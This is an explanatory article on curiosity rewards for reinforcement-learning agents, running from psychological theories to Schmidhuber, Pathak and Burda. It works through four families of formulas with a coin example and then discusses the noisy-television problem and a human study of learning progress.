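# Curiosity in Artificial Agents: Formal Theories, Random Wandering, and How Much Is Too Much

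## What does it mean for an artificial agent to be curious?

An artificial agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or a robot that maps a building. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. The reward usually measures how well the agent does some task. Artificial curiosity adds a second reward, which the agent calculates itself, for novelty, surprise or learning. Researchers have built curious agents since 1990, largely because agents without curiosity do badly where success is rare. They still disagree about what the second reward should measure and how much it should count.

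### A maze with one prize

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, put an agent into a three-dimensional map from the video game Doom. The map has nine rooms connected by corridors, and one room contains a vest. The agent sees only the picture on the screen, and at each step it can move forward, move left, move right or do nothing. It earns one point for reaching the vest and nothing for anything else. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 steps. The researchers used two fixed starting rooms, from which a perfect player needs about 270 or 350 steps to reach the vest.

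The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The point it gets for touching the vest is its task reward, which many papers call extrinsic reward. Before training, the policy is more or less arbitrary. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt earned more reward than the agent expected, and less likely if it earned less. The adjustment is proportional to R − b, where R is the attempt's total reward and b is the total the agent expected. An agent that has never touched the vest gets R = 0 every time and soon expects b = 0, so the adjustment is also zero and the agent learns nothing until it reaches the vest by accident. Coming within a few steps of the vest earns the same reward as pushing against a wall for 2,100 steps.

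Such accidents quickly become rare as the distance grows. In an easier version of the maze, each attempt began at one of seventeen places scattered over the map, some of them close to the vest. The agent with only a task reward could make progress in this version. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) notes of the same maze that a short random walk is likely to bump into the goal. In a random walk, each step is chosen by chance, regardless of where the walker has been or wants to go. The same kind of agent scored 0% when it started 270 steps away. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built another nine-room maze in a different simulator and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. With the task reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial.

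Pathak and colleagues gave the agent a world model, which predicts what the surroundings will do next, and rewarded the agent for prediction error, the gap between the prediction and what happened. This is called a curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward. A corridor that the agent has walked fifty times is easy to predict and earns almost no reward. An unfamiliar doorway earns more, so the policy shifts towards going through it. Once the room beyond is familiar, the next doorway earns more. The agent therefore no longer has to cross the whole map by luck before it gets any signal.

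The curious agent scored 100% when it started 270 steps away. When it started 350 steps away, it reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the agent without curiosity never did. The researchers ran each method three times, so the 66% is a rough figure that presumably means two runs out of three. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* repeated the experiment and got similar results. It also introduced a different curiosity method, which reached 100% in all three versions of the maze.

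An agent rewarded for getting nearer to the vest would also have solved the maze, but somebody would have had to know where the vest was. An intrinsic reward doesn't require that knowledge. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a reward that depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment, so a designer can give the same curiosity reward to an agent in a maze nobody has mapped.

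Every learning agent has to choose between repeating what has worked so far (exploiting) and trying something whose result it doesn't know (exploring). The agent without curiosity explores crudely, by occasionally ignoring its policy and picking an action at random. Curiosity lets the policy get better at exploring. When Pathak and colleagues removed the task reward, the curious agent still learned to follow corridors and on many occasions crossed the entire map, while an agent acting at random often got stuck against a wall. But once the agent knows the way to the vest, each step into a side room delays reaching it.

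### Where the idea came from

Psychologists faced this problem before engineers did. In the 1930s and 1940s, most of them explained behaviour by bodily needs such as food, sex and the avoidance of pain. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, collected cases of exploration that these needs did not explain well. A hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats, and a bird may approach a strange object at the risk of its life. Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y Exploracion*, the Spanish translation of a 1966 article, defined curiosity as the discomfort that comes from lacking information. This discomfort leads to what he called specific exploration, a search for the missing information. In diversive exploration, an animal seeks any kind of stimulation from any source, and Berlyne thought the causes of this had nothing to do with curiosity. By his definition, the agent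 in the maze is hardly curious, because it seeks any surprise rather than a particular piece of missing information.

Berlyne's account was easy to turn into a program because it relies on comparisons that a computer can make. In Berlyne's view, novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity attract exploration, and all of them depend on comparing either two things in view or what someone sees with what they expected. Berlyne also tested the idea that uncertainty is unpleasant by showing people blurred pictures. Preliminary results suggested that people would work harder to replace a blurred picture with a sharp version of it than with a sharp picture of something else.

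*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) credits Berlyne's 1960 work with the observation that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. What counts as intermediate also changes as the learner develops. Berlyne reports an experiment in which eight-week-old infants preferred to look at a moderately complex chequerboard, while twenty-week-old infants preferred one of 24 by 24 squares.

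The best-known account of curiosity as a response to missing information comes from the economist George Loewenstein. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in their own knowledge. The account was meant to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, and why the answer so often disappoints. It also implies that a person must already know something to notice the gap. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) describes a 2009 test of this that Loewenstein worked on. People answered trivia questions and rated their confidence and curiosity, and curiosity peaked when they had a good guess but weren't sure. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that people and animals sometimes explore in ways that increase their uncertainty, which a desire to close gaps would not explain.

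Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, built curiosity into neural networks in 1990, using a design he recounts in *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019). One network, the controller, chose actions, and another, the world model, predicted their effects. The controller was rewarded for the world model's errors, so it learned to produce events that the world model could not yet predict, and moved on as they became familiar. Pure randomness stays surprising forever, a flaw in the scheme that researchers now call the noisy television problem.

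Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore rewarded improvement in predictions instead of prediction error, and defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". In a test world with 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster under the curious controller than under random search. The curious controller had concentrated on the states where there was something to learn. The test world was small and artificial, and the tenfold gain was the best case, but the comparison is fair because random search was the usual way to train a world model at the time.

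Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, of the French research institute Inria, worked on the same principle in developmental robotics, which builds robots that acquire skills in stages, as infants do. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes the early stage as one in which the robot has no task and learns for the sake of learning. In experiments that Oudeyer and colleagues review, robots guided by learning progress (how fast their predictions are improving) developed their own curriculum.

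Nautilus describes an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, at another laboratory. The robot rocked back and forth and clenched its fists until it had little left to learn about its own movements. Then it accidentally knocked over a cup, earned a reward for what it learned, and began to try similar movements near the cup. Eventually it could pick up the cup and drop it at a chosen spot.

Recent work still emphasizes learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a shift in the field from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) holds that the patterns worth an agent's attention are those it can currently learn to predict or compress better, rather than random or trivial ones. Curiosity therefore depends on ability, much as it did with the infants and the chequerboards. The same pattern may seem random to one agent, be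 learnable for a more capable one, and already be familiar to a third. There is still no agreed definition that an engineer could simply implement, and each candidate can go wrong in its own way.

### Fixation, wandering and drift

If a curious agent in the maze never reaches the vest, its task score is zero, whatever the reason. Finding the reason requires looking at where the agent went and whether its world model improved.

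A fixated agent never leaves one source of reward. Pathak and colleagues imagine an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It cannot model the breeze well enough to predict each leaf, so its prediction error and curiosity reward stay high, even though the leaves are irrelevant to anything it needs to do. Burda and colleagues produced a version of this by putting a television in their maze, along with an action that switched to a random channel, and learning slowed drastically. The sign of fixation is that the agent's predictions stop improving while it stays where it is, though it may look very attentive.

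Wandering is a different failure, in which the agent keeps moving but its path is no better than chance. As a check, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, drawn from several distributions with various settings, and started the agent 270 steps from the vest. None of these agents reached it. An extra reward must therefore track something about the world, or the policy has nothing to learn from.

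A curiosity reward that shrinks to almost nothing may have a similar effect. In one experiment with the game Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level with no further training. After more training there, on curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a hard stretch, and everything before it was already familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly got worse.

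Drift is harder to recognise because the agent is learning, perhaps well, but about something other than its target, the particular question or unknown its curiosity was meant to be about. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward and used the game score only for evaluation. With one way of encoding the screen, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the player succeeds, so following curiosity also raises the score. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than the random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that either the score had little to do with what the agent was exploring or the agent explored inefficiently. Only the first is drift, and we can't tell from the score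 which one happened.

Strictly speaking, those agents could not drift from a target, because nobody had given them one; the high score was the experimenters' goal. Drift is a failure only relative to a target. Pathak and colleagues found that an agent that had first explored one maze out of curiosity alone later learned to find the vest in another maze faster than one starting from scratch. That would please an engineer who wanted general skills, but perhaps not one who had asked a specific question. The room an agent has to drift also matters. The iCub learned exactly the skill its programmer was hoping for, but according to Nautilus it had few alternatives, because it could not move away from the table and the cup stood right in front of it.

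### Three senses of "too much"

People who say that an agent is too curious may have quite different complaints. One is about weight. The usual recipe adds the two rewards together:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

Here β is the curiosity weight. Burda and colleagues set it to 0.01, without tuning, for five Atari games in which points are rare, and curiosity improved the score in four. Even a β this small can be too large. Suppose the curiosity reward in the maze averages 1 per step and never fades. With β at 0.01, an agent that goes straight to the vest in 270 steps collects 2.7 for curiosity and 1 for the vest, or 3.7 in all. An agent that avoids the vest and looks around for the full 2,100 steps collects 21. (This leaves out the discount that most algorithms apply to later rewards.) Real curiosity rewards do fade as the maze becomes familiar, but the example shows that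 the effect of β depends on how large the curiosity reward is, how long it lasts, and what ends the attempt.

Another complaint is about scope, the range of things the agent is curious about. Scope can vary independently of weight. An agent might give curiosity a large weight but apply it to a single question, or give it a small weight but apply it to everything it observes. Lowering β would not narrow the second agent's interests. Pathak and colleagues restricted scope by having their world model predict only the features of a scene that help identify the agent's own actions, so that, ideally, the agent would get no curiosity reward from moving leaves. Berlyne's specific exploration is narrower still, since it ends when the missing information arrives.

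The remaining complaint is that curious agents may give up too much for information. Oudeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach something new, and monkeys gave up some of their juice for an early hint about the size of the next reward, which the hint could not change. Whether the animals gave up too much depends on what the information was worth to them, and the same question arises for machines. Lopes and Montesano define the best exploration policy as the one that yields the best model at the smallest cost. Their example is a robot that maps something like air pollution and uses energy and time to take each measurement and travel between them. Finding the best policy exactly is generally intractable, so designers have to approximate it. They also have to decide which costs to include. If the robot's reward has no term for battery charge or for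 the time of the people waiting for the map, nothing penalizes it for draining the battery or keeping them waiting, even when β is very small.

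## How is curiosity written as a formula?

Researchers have proposed four main families of formulas for the curiosity reward, which is multiplied by β and added to the task reward. An agent can be rewarded for going where it has rarely been, for failing to predict what happens, for changing its beliefs, or for getting better at predicting. All four would give a high reward for an unfamiliar doorway in the maze. Their rewards differ when some of what the agent sees is random, as a few coin flips can show.

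Suppose an agent can look at one of three sources at each step. Source A always shows 0. Source B is a fair coin. Source C is a biased coin that shows heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. The agent knows all of this from the start, so it can only learn which way C is biased. A sensible curiosity reward would presumably send the agent to C for a while and then let it stop.

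The example measures surprise in bits. If the agent gave an event probability p, the event carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. An event the agent was sure of carries 0 bits, heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. The average surprise of a source is its entropy, written H. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.152 bits and tails carries 3.322 bits, so the coin's entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

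### Novelty

The simplest formula counts visits:

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

Here s is the agent's state, a is an action, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and β is the curiosity weight. The square root comes from statistics. After n plays of a slot machine, the average payout is probably within some margin of the true average. That margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many plays halve it. A gambler who always picks the machine with the highest average plus margin either has a good machine or soon learns that it is worse than that optimistic estimate.

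Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this reasoning from slot machines to agents that move around. Their agent values each action by the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √N(s, a)

R(s, a) is the average reward that action a has brought in state s so far. T(s′ | s, a) is the share of times that state s′ followed. The sum is over all such states, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ in each. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The bonus is part of Q, and each state's Q depends on the Q of the states after it, so a rarely tried action also raises the value of the steps that lead to it. The agent therefore plans routes to unfamiliar places instead of reaching them only by chance. Strehl and Littman proved that, with suitable settings,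 such an agent very probably acts almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps, and that this limit grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

Under this formula, the first look at any of the three sources earns β, the hundredth look at the same source earns β/10, and all hundred together earn about 18.6β. Counting visits guarantees that the agent will eventually look at C, but gives it no reason to prefer C.

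Counting also requires the agent to return to the same state, which rarely happens in a large world. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) give the example of a simulated walking body whose state and action together take 26 numbers to describe. If each number were sorted into only ten bins, the table of counts would need 10²⁶ entries.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around this with a pseudo-count. Their agent has a model that assigns a probability ρ to the current screen of a video game. The model then learns from the screen and assigns it a new probability, ρ′. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n, where n is the total number of screens so far, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

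N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297. The formula gives N = 2, as if the agent had seen this screen twice in a hundred screens. A smaller rise would mean a more familiar screen. Since the model treats similar screens alike, a screen can have a positive pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact arrangement of pixels.

Bellemare and colleagues checked this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with later crossings, though it remained a fraction of the true count. They also tested Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. An agent with a bonus of roughly 0.05/√N learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

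### Prediction error

Schmidhuber's 1990 agent, which earned its reward from the world model's mistakes, is the origin of the second family. In its general form,

curiosity reward = ‖prediction − outcome‖²

The double bars mean that the agent squares the difference between each predicted number and the actual one, then adds up the results. If the world model outputs probabilities, the surprise −log₂ p replaces this sum.

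The agent earns nothing from source A, because it always predicts 0 correctly. It earns 1 bit per flip from source B forever. For C's first flip, the agent averages over the two possible biases and expects heads with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so this flip also earns 1 bit. As the agent learns which way C is biased, the average falls, but only to 0.469 bits, since even a coin with a known bias is partly random. The agent is indifferent between the two coins at first but comes to prefer B, even though it can't learn anything from B. Squared error gives the same ordering, with 0.25 per flip for B and 0.09 for C once the agent knows the bias.

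What the agent tries to predict makes a great difference. Pathak and colleagues designed what they call an intrinsic curiosity module to keep moving leaves and the like out of the prediction. An encoder φ turns each observation, made up of four small greyscale frames, into a list of 288 numbers. An inverse model receives the lists for two successive observations, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action aₜ the agent took between them. The mistakes in these guesses train the encoder. A forward model then receives φ(sₜ) and aₜ and predicts the next list, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The reward is the forward model's error:

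curiosity reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where η is a scaling factor. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car with another driver. Guessing actions gives the encoder an obvious reason to represent what the agent controls. Why it would also represent the other driver's car is less clear.

In the coin example, this filter can also remove the reward for learning. Suppose the three sources look different. The picture then shows which source the agent chose, whichever face is up, so the encoder doesn't need to record the face. If it leaves the face out, the agent gets no reward from B's endless surprises, but it also gets none from C, so it has no incentive to learn which way C leans.

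Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, stopped predicting the future altogether. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns the current observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂, with adjustable weights θ, learns to reproduce that list from the observations the agent has collected:

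curiosity reward = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the method works because a neural network tends to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new pictures of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

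The design follows from a list of reasons why a prediction can fail. The predictor may have been trained on too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have missed the best available model. Only a shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. A fixed target network has no randomness, and the designer can ensure that the predictor is able to copy it, which removes two of the bad reasons. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, and unfamiliar inputs would then no longer produce a reward, but this didn't happen with the digits.

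Each coin has only two faces, so after a few flips the predictor can reproduce the target's output for every face, and the reward disappears for B and C alike. Random network distillation therefore has the form of a prediction error but behaves much like a visit count. A screen of static is harder because it never shows the same picture twice. In Montezuma's Revenge, even without access to the game's score, the agent consistently found more than half of the first level's rooms, and in one run it found 21 of the 24.

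### Expected information gain

Surprise mixes what the agent doesn't yet know with what nobody could predict. Information gain separates them by looking at the agent's beliefs. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, describes a 1995 system that first used it as a curiosity reward. In that system the reward was the difference between the agent's probabilities before and after an observation. Houthooft and colleagues apply the idea to beliefs about the world model itself:

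information gain = D[ p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ]

θ stands for the unknown settings of the world model, which for source C means a bias of 0.9 or 0.1. The history h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, a is the action it takes, and s′ is what it then sees. The agent's belief about θ is p(θ | h) before the observation and p(θ | h, a, s′) afterwards. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the belief has changed. To compute it, the agent takes log₂(new probability / old probability) for each possible θ, multiplies by the new probability, and adds up the results.

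Suppose C's first flip is heads. Before the flip, the agent assigned each bias a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each of these by that bias's probability of heads, which yields 0.45 and 0.05. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the new beliefs, 0.9 and 0.1. The gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. Tails would have given the same gain, with the two new beliefs swapped.

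An agent that is still deciding where to look doesn't know s′ yet, so it has to average over the possible outcomes. The average has a simple form:

expected information gain = H(S′ | h, a) − H(S′ | θ, h, a)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what it will see, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew exactly how the source worked. For C's first flip, the difference is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, as before. For A it is 0 − 0 = 0. For B it is 1 − 1 = 0, because the subtraction removes the randomness that made B look attractive.

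After one heads, the agent expects heads again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its prediction has an entropy of 0.680 bits. The second flip therefore gives 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits of information on average, and later flips give even less. All the flips together can't give more than 1 bit on average, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about which way C leans.

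If the second flip is tails, the agent returns to even odds and is less certain than before the flip. The information gain is still positive, at 0.737 bits, because the agent's belief changed a lot. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore has no reason to avoid evidence that might make it less certain, and would have some reason to seek it out.

An information gain of zero for source B is appropriate only if the agent is right about B. Suppose the coin is biased but the agent is completely certain it is fair. No number of heads can change its belief, so the information gain stays at zero and the agent never discovers its mistake. An agent that began with some doubt would earn a reward for checking, and the reward would shrink as the agent became more certain.

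### Learning progress

The fourth family measures improvement in the predictions themselves. If e is the error of the world model before it learns from an observation and e′ the error afterwards, learning progress is e − e′. Schmidhuber's 1991 system was an early version. He later gave the idea a stricter form:

curiosity reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

The history h now includes the latest observation. p_old is the model before it learns from that observation, and p_new is the model after. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to write down the model p and the corrections for its wrong predictions about h.

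A good world model therefore works like a program that compresses files, and the reward is the number of bits saved as the model improves. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) uses Newton's law of gravity as an example. Someone who knows the law, which takes only a few lines to write, can record where each falling apple started and some small corrections instead of its whole path. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can compress it well, and interesting while the compression is still improving, so interestingness is the rate of change of beauty. A dark room is always easy to compress and white noise can never be compressed, so neither allows any progress and both are boring.

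Suppose again that C's first flip is heads. The old model gave heads a probability of 0.5, so recording the flip takes 1 bit. The new model gives it 0.82, so recording the same flip takes −log₂ 0.82 = 0.286 bits. The progress is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, leaving out the bits needed to write down the models, which are about the same for both. For B, the old and new models are identical, so the progress is 1 − 1 = 0.

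Both models must be tested on the same data. Suppose instead that the agent already knows C's bias and compares its error on one flip with its error on the next. If tails comes first and heads second, the surprise falls from 3.322 bits to 0.152, which looks like 3.17 bits of progress although the agent has learned nothing. If the order is reversed, the surprise rises by the same amount, and the agent seems to have forgotten something.

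A controller can also learn where progress is likely before it gets there. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes, where each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box produces noise. The agent soon learns to open the next red box, even though it has never seen inside that one.

A program that only tracks how often digits follow one another can learn nothing from the decimal expansion of π and would treat it like source B, but a program that can search for short algorithms could eventually compress the whole sequence. Information gain has the same limit, since an agent can only revise its beliefs about the possibilities it considers.

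Learning progress, information gain and visit counts turn out to be close relatives. Bellemare and colleagues looked at the rise in log probability when a model learns from an observation, log ρ′ − log ρ, which they call prediction gain. It is the same quantity as the 0.714 bits above. For models that never become less likely to predict something after seeing it, they proved that

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N

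where N is the pseudo-count. Prediction gain is also at most 1/√N, so a bonus of 1/√N makes an agent explore at least as much as information gain would.

Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus bounded by a constant times 1/N can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour in every environment, because the agent may give up on an action too early. Bellemare and colleagues conclude from this that a bonus proportional to information gain produces too little exploration. This is a real objection for an agent that has to find the best policy even in the worst case, but it matters less for one that only has to learn how its surroundings work.

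### What the agent has to estimate

The table shows the reward for the first and hundredth looks at each source. By the hundredth look, the agent is practically certain of C's bias. The rows for surprise and information gain show averages over the possible outcomes.

| Curiosity reward | Source A | Source B | Source C | What the agent must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√N | 1, then 0.1 | 1, then 0.1 | 1, then 0.1 | How often it has been in this state, or in similar ones |
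| Surprise, in bits | 0, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0.469 | The probability of what it saw |
| Information gain, in bits | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0.531, then 0 | The probability of every possible world model, before and after |
| Learning progress, in bits | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0.714, then 0 | The errors of an old and a new model on the same data |

Only information gain and learning progress pick out C, and they are also the hardest to estimate. Prediction error is easier because it needs only one prediction and one observation, which the agent has at every step.

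Calculating information gain requires a probability for each way the world might work. Source C has only two, so the calculation fits on one line. In a neural network, every combination of weights is a different possible world model, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them, which is generally intractable. Houthooft and colleagues therefore use an approximation in their method, VIME. Each weight in their network has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, and the reward is the divergence between these simplified beliefs before and after an update. In one test, a simulated car earned a reward only for escaping from a valley, and an agent that explored by adding random noise to its actions almost never escaped. VIME performed significantly better on this and similar tasks.

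Learning progress is hard to measure mostly because the agent has to compare its current model with an earlier one. It has to keep the old model, or at least a record of how well it did. Testing both models on the whole history takes longer as the history grows, so Schmidhuber's implementations used only parts of it. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and gave this as a reason for using prediction error.

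Newer methods make it practical to reward an agent for reducing its prediction error. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate the error the previous world model would have made in the present situation. The reward is this estimate minus the current model's actual error. Because the estimate is an average, a single lucky or unlucky past observation has little influence on it. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise with a bell-shaped distribution, Hou and colleagues proved that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They also proved that comparing the current model with a single earlier one, without averaging, can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

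Error may also not be the right thing to track. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, argue that learning progress can't be measured directly and that every existing method relies on a proxy. A neural network's error may stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, presumably because useful structure was forming inside the network. It may also rise before it falls. A reward for falling error would be zero during the flat stretch and negative during the rise, so the agent might leave just before it would have learned.

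Blad and colleagues look at the network's weights instead. Each observation pushes the weights in some direction, and their method rewards observations that push on weights recent observations have moved in a consistent direction. Pushes from noise tend to cancel out. They acknowledge that this is a proxy too, since a network can keep changing in ways that never help with the task.

### Empowerment is not curiosity

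A fifth quantity often appears alongside these formulas, although it measures something else. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the amount of influence an agent could have over its own future observations. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings, that is, the most information the agent could send to its own sensors by choosing what to do:

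E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action, S′ is what it observes next, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might distribute its choices among its actions. Because S′ includes only what the agent observes, the formula doesn't count influence that the agent can't perceive.

The maximum matters because many actions may do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them evenly, its choice provides less than a tenth of a bit of information about what follows. If it picks the odd one out half the time, the figure is 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct options. The distribution that gives the maximum is hypothetical, so an agent can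 have high empowerment without ever using its options.

The difference from curiosity is easiest to see when mutual information is written out, as in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*:

mutual information = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Expected information gain has the same form, but it subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the agent knows θ, the way the world works, while empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the agent knows its own action. A light switch that the agent fully understands gives 1 bit of empowerment whenever the agent stands next to it, but no information gain. If flipping coin C is the only thing the agent can do, its empowerment is zero because it can't control the outcome, but it can still gain information about the coin.

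Schmidhuber objects that an agent seeking empowerment might prefer random inputs. The exact formula doesn't seem to have this flaw, since it subtracts any randomness that the agent's actions don't determine. An agent with a poor world model could still prefer random inputs if it mistook noise for the result of its own actions. According to Schmidhuber, the researchers who proposed empowerment assumed that the agent already had a good model. Exact values also take a great deal of computation, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out, so in practice agents use approximations.

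*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has. The paper's main hypothesis is that exploring increases empowerment, because an agent that understands its surroundings better can do more with them. If so, an agent seeking only control would still have a reason to explore, but only until further knowledge gave it no new options. For instance, knowing which way coin C is biased would not help an agent that can only flip it.

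## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise, and does rewarding progress cure it?

A reward for prediction error fades as an agent gets to know a place, except where events are random. If a television has 200 pixels that each turn black (0) or white (1) at random in every new picture, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel. That prediction is always off by 0.5 on every pixel, so the squared error is 200 × 0.25 = 50 for every picture. The error for an ordinary wall may also start near 50, but it falls to zero once the world model has learned what the wall looks like, so after enough training the television is the only source of reward left.

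Getting stuck on noise is known as the noisy television problem. Burda and colleagues explain that even with a perfect world model, an agent's expected reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent seeks out the most random events it can find.

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from the agent's ignorance, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the world. But the boundary depends on the agent. Burda and colleagues point out that an event causes the same trouble as a random one if the agent's world model is too simple, or has too little information, to predict it.

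An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck on noise even when it knows the source is random. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, at a moment the agent can't foresee, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, which responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent knows the display's rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. If it is rewarded for surprise, it still does best by keeping the display, however much it discounts later rewards.

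### Who holds the remote control?

Burda and colleagues had not noticed agents getting stuck on noise in their experiments with games, so in 2018 they added a television to a nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Without the television, agents with both a task reward and a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly. This happened whether the world model predicted features from an inverse model, which infers the agent's actions, or features from a random network. In some of the longer runs, the agents eventually reached the goal consistently despite the television.

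A television that runs by itself shows static whatever the agent does. With a remote control, the agent decides when a new picture appears but not what it shows, which is how *CIG* (2026) defines the setting that traps agents rewarded for prediction error. The filter that Pathak and colleagues designed to ignore moving leaves may work on a television that runs by itself, because the pictures contain no clue to the agent's actions. But a sudden change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so tracking the change helps the inverse model identify the agent's action.

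Hou and colleagues measured how much noise reduces exploration in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many the agent visited. An agent using the inverse-model filter visited 90.92% of them. When the researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, the agent visited 12.80%.

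### People and the unlearnable monster

People also have to decide whether a hard problem is worth more of their time. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. The answer depended on a single visible feature in the easiest family, on a combination of two features in the hardest learnable family, and on chance in the fourth. After 15 practice turns with each family, the players had 250 turns on which they could choose any family.

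The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and gave the other 186 no goal. Players preparing for the test spent 36.92% of their turns on the random family, while the others spent 23.43%. An even split would have been 25%. Wanting to learn evidently doesn't protect people from noise, and may make them more vulnerable to it.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choices from the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses for a family and from learning progress, the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. A model that used both measures fitted better than a model that used either alone for more than 70% of players in each group. Among players whose choices mostly followed progress, 64.29% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 34.98% of those who mostly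 sought out families they were getting wrong. The researchers sorted players by their behaviour rather than assigning them strategies, so better learners may simply have been better at noticing their own progress.

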